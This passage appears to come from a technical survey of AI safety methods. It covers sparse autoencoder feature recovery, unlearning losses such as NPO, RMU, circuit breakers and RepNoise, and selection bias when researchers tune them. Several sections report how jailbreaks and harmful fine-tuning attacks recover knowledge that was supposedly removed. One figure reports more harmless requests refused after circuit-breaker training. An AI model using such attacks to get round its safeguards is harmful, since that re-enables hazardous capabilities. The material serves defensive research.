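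Even with the correct L0, an SAE may not recover the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built a harder toy model with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, which forces many of their directions to overlap. They set L0 to 20, the average number of active features. With a realistic mix of common and rare features, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which learn features in nested groups, from broad to specific) recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the data.

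The recovered features were almost all among the most common. This is worrying for safety work because many dangerous concepts are probably rare in ordinary text. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. Both methods had the same L0, but TopK limits the number of active features in each sample, while BatchTopK limits the total across the whole batch.

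The same researchers trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with parts of the network frozen at random values or held close to them. These SAEs scored 0.69 on a test of recognising concepts from a few features, while normal SAEs scored 0.72. The peak near an L0 of 200 is therefore only modest evidence that SAEs find the model's real features at that setting.

### Penalising similar directions

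Blended and absorbed features often point in similar directions, so researchers have also tried penalising similarity itself. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add an orthogonality term to a BatchTopK SAE:

γ · average over i of (max_j cos(W_i, W_j))²

Here W_i is the decoder direction of feature i, and the maximum corresponds to the feature most similar to i. Comparing all pairs of 65,536 features would be slow, so each training step divides the features at random into eight groups and compares them only within groups. The coefficient γ is 0.25. The term makes feature directions orthogonal, whereas gradient projection makes training steps orthogonal to a safety gradient.

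In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with L0 at 70, OrtSAE had 65% less absorption than an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and 15% less composition, the merging of independent concepts such as "red" and "square" into "red square". The paper's "9% more distinct features" means that 9% of OrtSAE's features had no close match in the BatchTopK SAE, compared with 1.5% the other way round.

The table gives results for layer 20 of two models, again with L0 at 70. The last column shows how well removing a few features eliminates a misleading association, such as using gender to predict someone's profession.

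| Model and SAE | Variance explained | Similarity to nearest feature | Absorption rate | Association removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 84.3% | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | 81.1% | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE | 83.6% | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Llama-3-8B, BatchTopK | 76.9% | 0.327 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
| Llama-3-8B, Matryoshka | 72.2% | 0.149 | 0.022 | 0.191 |
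| Llama-3-8B, OrtSAE | 76.2% | 0.107 | 0.070 | 0.151 |

OrtSAE more than halved absorption on both models, while explained variance fell by less than one percentage point. Matryoshka SAEs did even better on absorption and association removal, but their reconstructions were clearly worse.

The training penalises similarity directly, so lower similarity is not independent evidence of better features. The composition measure uses only decoder directions, so some of its improvement may also be a direct effect of the penalty. The absorption and association results are more convincing. However, the main experiments used L0 values from 25 to 130, all below the range that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for the same layer. The penalty may partly correct blending of features that a higher L0 would have prevented.

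Korznikov and colleagues vary the number of groups from 4 to 64. With more groups, each feature has fewer possible neighbours, which weakens the penalty. Average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.20, and absorption rose slightly. The researchers do not report how the results change with γ.

Jin and colleagues tested the coefficient of a related penalty at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10. Absorption and similarity fell steadily as the coefficient rose. Reconstruction held up to 5 but began to worsen at 10, so they chose 5. This trade-off is much gentler than the sudden collapse in the Ultra-DPO experiment, though the chosen value is only half of one that harms reconstruction.

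Miller and colleagues use coefficients of at most 0.0001, but their penalty is not necessarily weaker, because they sum over pairs of features instead of averaging. Each step covers 1,024 features, or 523,776 pairs, so 0.0001 times the sum equals about 52 times the average.

Miller and colleagues report that the penalty made interventions more isolated without lowering accuracy on school maths problems. In one example, they replaced the feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model correctly solved the same problem with Aquaman in place of Mike. They had fine-tuned the language model with the SAE inserted, so the result doesn't show that the penalty would find equally separate features in an unchanged model.

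### When features should overlap

The main problem with pushing features toward orthogonality is that some concepts are related. Lack of room matters less. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 65,536 features can't all be at right angles, but a typical similarity between two features could be as low as about 0.02.

Suppose the model's true directions for "dog" and "wolf" are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If a strong orthogonality penalty keeps the SAE's "dog" feature in place and forces its "wolf" feature to (0, 1), the SAE can reconstruct a wolf only by combining 0.6 of "dog" with 0.8 of "wolf". The feature directions no longer overlap, but the "dog" feature now activates on every wolf, so the SAE needs two active features where one would have been enough.

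A similar problem may arise when an SAE covers a curved, continuous concept with many features, each responding to a small part of it. Neighbouring features should then have similar directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for such features in public SAEs for Gemma-2-2b. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 features with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but these were a small minority. Very similar neighbours were more common in Inception-v1, an image network. A penalty based only on similarity treats neighbours on a curve the same way as needless duplicates.

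Several methods try to be more selective. Jin and colleagues weight their penalty by how strongly features activate, because uniform pressure could push a rare feature away from a valid direction before the feature has settled. They acknowledge that their method may still suppress distinct concepts whose directions are moderately similar. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* applies its orthogonality term only to top-level features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead changes how the SAE selects features, to limit interference between levels of a hierarchy while tolerating it within a level.

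Another option is to leave the decoder directions alone. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) shows that overlap sometimes helps reconstruction, and that an SAE can reduce unwanted responses by adjusting its encoder. For example, the encoder could detect wolves using a direction that doesn't respond to dogs, while the decoder keeps the true "wolf" direction, which overlaps with "dog".

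### The same settings, different features

The structure inside a network can depend on the random seed. In a small experiment, researchers trained an autoencoder to reproduce colours, with extra loss terms meant to arrange its internal representations as a colour wheel. They began with six colours and added the others later. Among runs that differed only in their seed, about a quarter produced a crumpled wheel with colours out of order. Training on all the colours from the start solved the problem. Early training seems to have created a structure that later training could not undo, as with an SAE that starts with too low an L0.

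The features an SAE learns also vary with its random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reported that two runs on Llama-3-8B shared only about 30% of their features, as cited in Delisle and Tan's *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Delisle and Tan's own experiments used GPT-2, an older small model, and ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. On average, only 6.4% of the top 50 features in one TopK run had a close match in another.

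They trace this to a single direction that accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2's activations. TopK limits how many features are active but not how strong they are, which means many different sets of features can rebuild that direction equally well. For example, the vector (1, 0) could come from one feature of strength 1, or from two features, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a strength of 0.83. Both give the same reconstruction, but the total strength is 1 in the first case and 1.67 in the second, so an L1 penalty would favour the first.

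Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK SAE raised the share of matched top features from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. Removing the sparsity penalty had therefore also made the most important features less reproducible. The two Gemma models, where one direction dominates less, had little of this problem even without the penalty.

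Delisle and Tan also found a remedy that needs no new loss coefficient. They subtracted the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top features then matched across seeds, but the share across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%.

For an existing SAE, they suggest excluding features aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking. They tested this by using top-ranked features to switch a model between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. In Pythia-1.4B, another small model, the success rate rose from 0% to 31.9%. It reached only 9% in GPT-2 and about 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

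## How do methods that push a model away from harmful content keep the rest of it intact?

These methods combine two loss terms. A push term changes the model's outputs or activations on harmful text (the forget set), while a preserve term holds them steady on ordinary text (the retain set). The two are easier to balance when the push has a natural stopping point. Even then, the preserve term often fails to protect harmless knowledge that is closely related to the harmful material.

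### A push with no floor

The simplest push term is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of harmful text. With a preserve term, the loss is

L = E_forget[log p(x)] + λ·E_retain[−log p(x)]

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x. The second term is the usual prediction loss on the retain set.

A log-probability has no lower limit, so training that minimizes the log-probability of harmful text can keep reducing the loss long after the text has become too unlikely to matter. Cutting a probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers its natural logarithm by 4.6, and cutting it by another factor of 100 lowers it by another 4.6. The gradient of log p with respect to a token's logit is 1 − p, so it grows as the token becomes less likely, from 0.5 at a probability of 50% to almost exactly 1 at one in a million.

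A fixed weight λ on the harmless-answer loss may be unable to limit a push like this. Suppose that each reduction of 1 in the log-probability of a harmful answer raises the loss on a related harmless answer by 0.3. With λ = 1, each reduction lowers the total loss by 0.7, so training never converges and the loss on the harmless answer rises indefinitely. With λ = 4, each reduction would raise the total loss by 0.2, so the model forgets nothing. The behavior switches at λ ≈ 3.3, and no value of λ produces moderate forgetting. Real trade-offs are less rigid because the damage from each reduction changes during training.

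Training also stops after a set number of steps, often before the damage becomes severe. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) used gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples as a baseline, with medical instructions as the retain set. On four Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions stayed within five percentage points of the original model's. The models complied with none of the plain harmful requests, but between 21% and 42% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, so the main weakness of gradient ascent here was that the forgetting was too narrow.

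### A push that fades

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) reduces the push as the harmful text becomes less likely. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, describe it as an adaptation of DPO, designed to avoid the collapse into gibberish that is common with gradient ascent. NPO keeps only the rejected response from each pair that DPO would use. Its push term is

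L_NPO = (2/β)·E_forget[log(1 + r^β)], with r = p(x)/p_ref(x)

The ratio r compares the trained model's probability for the harmful text with the reference model's. This loss can't fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the gradient of log p(x), as in gradient ascent, multiplied by an adaptive weight:

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so r = 1 and W = 1, and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, once the harmful text is 100 times less likely than at the start, r = 0.01 and W = 0.02/1.01 ≈ 0.02, so the push has lost 98% of its strength.

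In the earlier example, where forgetting damages a related harmless answer, training with λ = 1 now settles when W falls to 0.3. At that point r ≈ 0.18, so the harmful answer has about 18% of its original probability. With λ = 2, training settles at r ≈ 0.43. Changing λ therefore changes the amount of forgetting gradually, whereas gradient ascent had only two outcomes.

NPO adds a second number to choose, β, which sets how quickly the push fades. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the same example settles only when r is about 3 in 100 million. Because r covers the whole text, each token in a 100-token answer would need to become only about 16% less likely.

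### Pushing towards a uniform distribution

Sasaki and colleagues' own method gives the push a floor in a different way. They want a model that keeps one chosen subject, such as medicine, and forgets everything else, including harmful content that nobody thought to list. Instead of a forget set, they use text that the model generates itself:

L = λ·E_p[log p(x)] + (1 − λ)·E_retain[−log p(x)]

Here λ multiplies the push. The average E_p runs over the model's own text, which allows them to rewrite the push as

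E_p[log p(x)] = KL(p‖uniform) − T·log V

where T is the length of the text and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A KL divergence is never negative, so the push can't go below −T·log V. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the floor is −11.5 per token. The model reaches it when it considers every token equally likely, and after that there is nothing left to push.

The balance between the two terms mattered little in most of the experiments. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B with medicine as the retained subject. Each of the last two columns shows how often the model complied with each of two sets of requests.

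| λ | Medical accuracy | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 35.6% | 9.0%, 11.5% | 1.8%, 2.7% |
| 0.4 | 34.9% | 2.0%, 0.9% | 0.7%, 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 36.1% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.3% |
| 0.8 | 35.3% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.1%, 0.2% |

Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the push 16 times as strong relative to the preserve term but barely changes medical accuracy. On the two larger models, and in every run with mathematics as the retained subject, the compliance rate was at most 1% at every λ. With medicine as the retained subject, OLMo-2-1B still complied with up to 12% of plain harmful requests at λ = 0.8, and its rates all fell to 1% or less only at λ = 0.95.

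This stability probably comes as much from the method's goal as from the form of its loss. The method gives up most of what other methods try to preserve, so its two loss terms conflict less. OLMo-2-7B solved 71% of school maths problems before the medical version of the training and 0.4% afterwards. Part of the safety also comes from a separate check that replaces near-uniform output with a fixed refusal. The forgetting is also shallow. When Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned one of these models on 400 general instructions, its compliance rate rose to about 40%.

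### Steering activations to a random vector

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) acts on activations instead of probabilities. Its loss is

L = E_forget‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α·E_retain‖h(x) − h_ref(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the trained model's representation of a text at a chosen layer, and h_ref(x) is the reference model's. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction fixed before training, and c sets how far along that direction the target lies. The retain weight α multiplies the preserve term. Both terms are squared distances, so neither can fall below zero.

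Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, explain why this disrupts harmful answers. If training succeeds, the later layers receive nearly the same meaningless vector for every harmful question, so they produce low-confidence tokens and the answer is wrong or nonsensical. The near-constant vector also hinders jailbreaks that use gradients to search for tokens to add to the prompt, because changing a token hardly changes the vector and the gradient is of little use. The knowledge becomes harder to reach, but it may still be in the model.

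Dang and colleagues tested RMU on Zephyr-7B, a chat model, with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. They measured forgetting with WMDP, a set of four-option questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and preservation with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. When they applied RMU at layer 7, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 28.8% on biology and from 43.5% to 28.8% on cybersecurity, where guessing would score 25%. MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%.

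### Why the target's length depends on the layer

When Dang and colleagues kept c at 6.5 and moved the intervention to other layers, RMU worked well in layers 3 to 10 and poorly in layers 11 to 31. The length, or norm, of the activations explains the pattern. In the early layers, forget-set activations were shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, their length hardly changed, and the forget loss did not converge.

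A two-dimensional example suggests a reason. Let u = (0, 1), so that the target is (0, 6.5), and suppose a harmful text has the activation (3, 0). The squared distance to the target is 9 + 42.25 = 51.25. Adding 6.5u removes 82% of it and leaves the original content, the 3, unchanged. If the activation is (30, 0) instead, the squared distance is 942.25, and adding 6.5u removes only about 4% of it. To remove the rest, training has to erase the original content. That is probably much harder than adding a constant vector, especially if harmless text uses some of the same content and the retain term has a weight of 1,200.

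Dang and colleagues found that a larger c made the model forget more of the hazardous material but also caused a significant drop on MMLU, so using a very large c everywhere would not solve the problem. They also found that later layers respond less to noise in their input, which is another reason those layers need a larger c.

Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed c with a multiple of the activation's original length:

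c(x) = β·‖h_ref(x)‖

With β = 5, the target has length 15 for the activation of length 3 and length 150 for the activation of length 30. In both cases, adding the target vector removes 25/26, or 96%, of the squared distance, so the difficulty of the push no longer depends on the layer's scale.

Adaptive RMU worked in most layers. Compared with RMU, it lowered average accuracy in layers 11 to 31 by 15.6% on hazardous biology questions and 9.6% on cybersecurity questions. The gain was smaller at layer 7, where RMU already worked. Biology accuracy there fell from 28.8% to 23.7%, slightly worse than guessing, while MMLU accuracy fell by a further 1.8 points.

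The method still has coefficients to tune. Dang and colleagues chose β by trying 2, 3, 5 and 10, and acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem of setting the coefficient. But one β can serve many layers, whereas RMU needs a separate search for c for each layer.

### Different models, very different coefficients

Later work shows that RMU's coefficients transfer poorly. Diamant and colleagues tuned RMU for Llama-3-8B to remove as much hazardous knowledge as possible with the least damage to MMLU scores. They chose c = 30 for biology and c = 100 for cybersecurity, with α = 5 for both. Compared with the Zephyr settings, c is up to 15 times as large and α is 240 times smaller. The two domains also needed learning rates that differed by a factor of ten.

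Even with the chosen settings, Llama's MMLU accuracy fell from 60% to 40% after biology unlearning and to 23%, no better than guessing, after cybersecurity unlearning. The published RMU version of Zephyr lost only about one point. The damage from the same method can therefore vary greatly between models, at least with the amount of tuning that a comparison paper gives each method.

MMLU can also miss damage close to the forgotten subject, because few of its questions concern microbiology or computer security. Diamant and colleagues therefore used GPT-5.2 to write 100 safe questions in each domain on topics closely related to the hazardous ones. The table shows the results for biology. The jailbreak column gives the highest accuracy that any of several attacks recovered. OrthoGrad projects the forget gradient to protect the retain set.

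| Model and method | Hazardous questions | Hazardous questions with jailbreak | MMLU | Nearby safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1% | – | 60.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Llama-3-8B, OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 38% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9% | – | 58.7% | 98% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 57.6% | 47% |
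| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 25.3% | 51.7% | 42.3% | 26% |
| Zephyr-7B, OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 47.4% | 52.7% | 36% |

RMU resisted the attacks best, while jailbreaks recovered much of the knowledge that NPO and OrthoGrad had seemed to remove. NPO's push away from harmful content weakens during training and may have stopped too early, but the choice of coefficients could also explain the results in the table.

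Every method in the table lost at least half of its accuracy on the nearby safe questions, including RMU on Zephyr, whose MMLU score looked good. The questions were easy for the original models, so difficulty can't explain the drops. The set is small, but the drops are far too large to be sampling error. A human expert checked only the cybersecurity questions.

The retain set probably explains much of this. Dang and colleagues, for example, used general Wikipedia text, which contains little advanced microbiology, so the preserve term barely constrains the model on that subject, whatever its weight. Similarly, Azarbal and colleagues found that sycophancy corrections about one topic did not protect another. In a further test, Diamant and colleagues put several solved questions on safe biology before each safe question. The original Zephyr scored 99% with these examples, while the RMU version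 fell from 47% to 25%. More biology in the prompt seems to have triggered the misdirection more reliably.

### Turning activations to a right angle

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, avoid choosing a target length. They remark that RMU's form of loss needs extensive tuning of that length. Their method, Representation Rerouting, compares the trained model's activation on a harmful text with the reference model's activation on the same text:

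L_push = ReLU(cos(h(x), h_ref(x)))

ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If h_ref is (1, 0), an activation of (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6 with h_ref, so the loss is 0.6. Turning the activation to (0, 1) brings the loss to zero. Turning it further, to (−0.6, 0.8), makes the cosine −0.6, but the loss stays at zero, so the loss doesn't push the activation past a right angle. Without the ReLU, training would keep turning the activation until it pointed opposite to h_ref. The cosine also doesn't depend on length, so activations of length 3 and length 30 in the same direction have the same loss.

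The preserve term is the distance ‖h(x) − h_ref(x)‖ on the retain set, without the square that RMU uses. The coefficients change over the T steps of training. At step t they are

c_push = a·(1 − t/2T) and c_keep = a·t/2T

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zou and colleagues used a = 10 and T = 150. The coefficient on the push term starts at 10, falls to 7.5 halfway through training, and ends at 5, while the coefficient on the preserve term rises from 0 to 2.5 to 5. The preserve term would have little effect at first, because the model has not yet moved, and it gains weight as the push takes effect.

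Changing the constant a multiplies both coefficients by the same factor, which changes the overall strength of training but not the ratio of the coefficients. The schedule fixes that ratio in advance, but the actual balance between the two loss terms still depends on the model, because the preserve term grows with the length of the activations and the cosine term does not. Zou and colleagues used a = 5 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and chose their settings using attacks from HarmBench's validation set.

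Across ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3. Scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell by less than 0.1 on both models. But both models refused more harmless requests from real users, with the refusal rate rising from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3.

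Zou and colleagues also swapped the cosine for other push losses, averaging over six attacks.

| Model and push loss | Attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 2.8% | 7.1 |
| Mistral, cosine | 7.0% | 7.5 |
| Llama-3, RMU | Did not converge | – |
| Llama-3, new random positive target at each step | 9.7% | 8.0 |
| Llama-3, cosine | 2.5% | 8.0 |

On Mistral, the RMU loss blocked more attacks than the other loss but harmed conversation more. On Llama-3, it failed completely. Zou and colleagues describe the RMU target in this test as a random unit vector. If they left the vector's length at 1, it may have been much shorter than the activations, and the failure would then be expected from Dang and colleagues' results. The comparison is better evidence that RMU is hard to tune than that it can't work on Llama-3.

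Llama-3 normally refuses harmful requests, so a harmful request followed by a harmful answer may not produce the activations that the method should push the model away from. Adding examples that contain only the harmful answer helped solve this and cut attack success from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set cut it further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable.

### Making harmful knowledge hard to relearn

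Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it on harmful examples, and a method that merely hides harmful knowledge gives little protection against this. RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Representation Noising*, aims to remove the information that such an attacker would build on. It combines three terms:

L = L_harmless + λ₁·L_noise − λ₂·L_harmful

L_harmless and L_harmful are the ordinary prediction losses on harmless and harmful text. Subtracting L_harmful is gradient ascent, and L_harmless is the preserve term. The new term compares the distribution of the model's representations Z of harmful inputs X with random noise:

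L_noise = KL(p(Z|X) ‖ N(0, I))

N(0, I) is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one in every dimension. If the representations of all harmful texts followed this distribution, they would contain no information about which text the model had read. The noise term would then reach its minimum of zero, whereas the gradient ascent term would still have no lower bound.

Rosati and colleagues argue that gradient ascent alone can break the link between a representation and the harmful output but leave the representation itself informative, so fine-tuning can quickly restore the link. They apply the noise term layer by layer. Because the KL divergence is hard to estimate for these representations, they replace it with maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the difference between two sets of samples.

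The method was tested on Llama-2-7B-chat by fine-tuning the model on 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs at three learning rates. A classifier scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Before the attack | After the attack, lowest to highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.74, 0.72, 0.73 |
| Gradient ascent only | 0.24 | 0.74, 0.74, 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent and preserve term | 0.05 | 0.70, 0.75, 0.77 |
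| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.12, 0.13, 0.12 |

Gradient ascent alone made the model more harmful before any attack. Adding the preserve term corrected this but gave almost no protection against an attack with 10,000 examples. Adding the noise term provided nearly all the protection, which supports the argument that the information in the representations matters. Rosati and colleagues limit their claim to attacks that use the same kind of harmful data as the defence, so the result doesn't show that RepNoise would stop an attacker with very different examples.

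### Preserving one direction in several layers

A preserve term can also work without a push, when the aim is to stop training from damaging refusals. It has to cover the right layers as well as the right kind of text. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The data contained nothing harmful, but the rate of harmful answers to 300 test prompts rose from 10.0% to 20.3% on the smaller model and from 13.3% to 25.3% on the larger one. The effect did not appear in the other models they tried, or with a different mathematics dataset.

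Their remedy first finds a safety direction in each layer. For 520 harmful prompts, they ran the original model on one refusal and one compliant answer, and took the average difference between the two activations. With S_ℓ as this direction, scaled to length 1, the drift in layer ℓ is

d_ℓ = (h_ℓ − h_ℓ,ref)·S_ℓ

and the training loss is

L = L_task + λ·(1/|M|)·Σ_{ℓ in M} d_ℓ²

where M is the set of penalized layers and |M| is their number. The penalty leaves the model free to change in every direction at right angles to S_ℓ. Training computes it on the reasoning examples alone, so it needs no separate set of safe answers.

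To choose M, Zhu and colleagues compared how much fine-tuning had changed each layer's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. On the 7B model, layers 15 to 19 changed most on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones, and penalizing those five layers reduced the rate of harmful answers to 11.3%. They then extended the penalty to layer 23. The table shows the average drift on harmful prompts, and negative numbers mean movement away from refusal.

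| Penalized layers | Harmful answers | Drift in layers 20–23 | Drift in layer 24 | Drift in layers 25–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | −15.06 | −19.30 | −103.97 |
| 15–19 | 11.3% | +0.56 | −2.66 | −104.35 |
| 15–23 | 19.3% | +0.03 | −5.90 | −47.26 |

Penalizing more layers made the model less safe. Zhu and colleagues explain this as compensation, in which the task still requires the model to adapt, so blocking the change in layers 20 to 23 moves it to layer 24, the first layer without a penalty. Drift in layer 24 more than doubled, but it was still less than a third of the drift with no penalty. Drift fell in every other group of later layers, including by more than half in the last three layers. Compensation may be part of the explanation, but drift along this direction doesn't predict safety well here.

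The 3B model showed the opposite pattern. Penalizing layers 20 to 26 almost eliminated the average drift there but left it unchanged in the layers above, and the rate of harmful answers fell only to 18.7%. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 lowered the rate to 10.0%, the same as before fine-tuning. Penalizing only layers 20 and 21 made the average size of the drift in the next five layers 2.8 times as large. The rate of harmful answers was then 14.3%, but accuracy on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge fell to 46%, compared with 69% for the original model.

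Zhu and colleagues propose extending the penalty only to neighbouring layers that fine-tuning changed more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. This rule fits both models, but they developed it using those same two models.

The penalty also restored safety differently in the 7B and 3B models. After plain fine-tuning, the 7B model wrote a long chain of reasoning before 60% of its answers to harmful prompts. With the penalty, it did so for only 18%, but when it did, its answers were harmful about as often as without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked largely by suppressing the long reasoning that fine-tuning had taught, at least on harmful prompts. The 3B model still reasoned at length before every answer, but those answers became much less harmful.

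The choice of λ had an irregular effect. On the 3B model, with layers 19 to 32 penalized, the results were as follows:

| λ | Harmful answers | Safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 57.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 64.9% |
| 0.05 | 10.3% | 67.4% |
| 0.1 | 18.0% | 67.7% |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 69.6% |
| 1 | 9.3% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 66.6% |

The penalty helped at every strength tried, over a 500-fold range. But the rate of harmful answers nearly doubled between λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1 and then fell again, which a simple trade-off between two losses would not predict. Scoring noise can't explain the jump, because rescoring the same answers changed the rate by at most 1.3 points. Each setting was trained only once, with the same seed, so the jump of about 8 points may reflect ordinary variation between runs. Zhu and colleagues attribute a rise of the same size on the 7B model to penalizing too many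 layers. Repeating both experiments with several seeds would show whether either effect is real.

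## Does tuning the weights make published results look better than they are?

Tuning made at least one well-known safety method look much stronger than it is. RepNoise, which turns a model's representations of harmful text into noise, blocked nearly every attack in its main published comparison, but with other seeds it often fails completely. For most other methods, nobody has published the repeated runs needed to measure this effect.

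### How picking the best result inflates it

A training run's score depends partly on luck, such as the order of the data, so researchers who try several configurations and report the best one tend to pick a lucky run. Selection bias from tuning is the gap between the best configuration's score and the score it would get on a fresh test.

Suppose researchers run each of nine values of λ once, and all nine are equally good, with an average score of 50. Single runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of the nine should land about 22 points (1.5 standard deviations) above the mean. The researchers would report 72, but the winning value would average 50 over repeated runs. An equally good rival method that they ran only once would seem to lose by 22 points on average.

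| Configurations tried | Expected bias, in standard deviations | One run each | Average of five seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 13 points | 6 points |
| 9 | 1.49 | 22 points | 10 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 38 points | 17 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 49 points | 22 points |

Averaging over seeds reduces the bias because it reduces the random variation in each score. Giving the competing method nine tries as well would make the comparison fair, but both scores would still be 22 points too high.

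Tuning usually finds real improvements too. Suppose the true quality of the nine configurations also varies, again with a standard deviation of 15. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 15²) ≈ 21, and the best should land about 32 points above the mean. Half of that lead is real and half is luck. In general, the real share is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of true quality and σ that of luck. Tuning is fairly harmless when the coefficient matters much more than the seed.

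Published results can mislead if researchers choose weights based on test results, tune their own method more than the baselines, or report only one random seed.

### Choosing weights on the test

Rosati and colleagues searched for RepNoise's settings over five values of one loss coefficient, six of the other, seven learning rates and three training lengths. A full grid would contain 630 combinations. For the search results they show, they used the strongest attack in their main comparison, which fine-tunes the model on 10,000 harmful examples and raises an undefended model's harmfulness score to 0.73.

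| Change to RepNoise's chosen settings | Harmfulness after the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.74 |
| Two passes over the data instead of one | 0.78 |
| Coefficient β ten times larger | 0.38 |
| Coefficient β ten times smaller | 0.75 |
| Coefficient β 4,000 times larger | 0.65 |

Most of these changes remove nearly all the protection. The same attack was used to help select the settings, so its score of 0.12 is not an independent test. The other attacks on this task in the main comparison differ only in learning rate and number of examples, so they are not very independent either.

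The paper uses β inconsistently. In the main formula it multiplies the gradient ascent term, but in the step-by-step algorithm it multiplies the noise term. Anyone who tries to reproduce the method could easily assign the weights to the wrong terms.

Some evidence suggests that the settings were not simply overfitted to the attack examples. Rosati and colleagues withheld five categories of harm while training the defence, then attacked with examples from those categories. Harmfulness stayed at or below 0.14, compared with 0.40 to 0.81 without the defence. The settings therefore worked on new kinds of harmful request, at least within one dataset and with one seed.

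Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that 75.3% of RepNoise's test items also appeared in the data used to train the defence and carry out the attack. It isn't clear which way this biases the results, because overlap with the defence's training data should make the defence look better, while overlap with the attack data should make the attack look better.

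A test can also leak into training through a software fault. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Its loss is a weighted sum of a term for resisting these attacks and a term for preserving general ability. In an updated version of the paper, they report that a software library had replaced the seeds they set with a default seed. As a result, the test attacks presented their data only in orders already used in TAR's training. Changing the seed in the original code would not have revealed the problem, because the library would have overridden the new seed too.

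Researchers may also adapt a defence to the attacks that will later test it. Tamirisa and colleagues added one type of attack to TAR's training because it had broken earlier versions. For the two test attacks of that type, accuracy on hazardous biology questions after the attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

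Those two attacks account for only about 2.2 points of the 9.7-point fall in the average. Results on the other 24 must have improved by about 8 points on average, so the change helped well beyond the attacks that prompted it. But results on those two attacks no longer show how well TAR would resist an unanticipated attack.

### Tuning one method harder than its rivals

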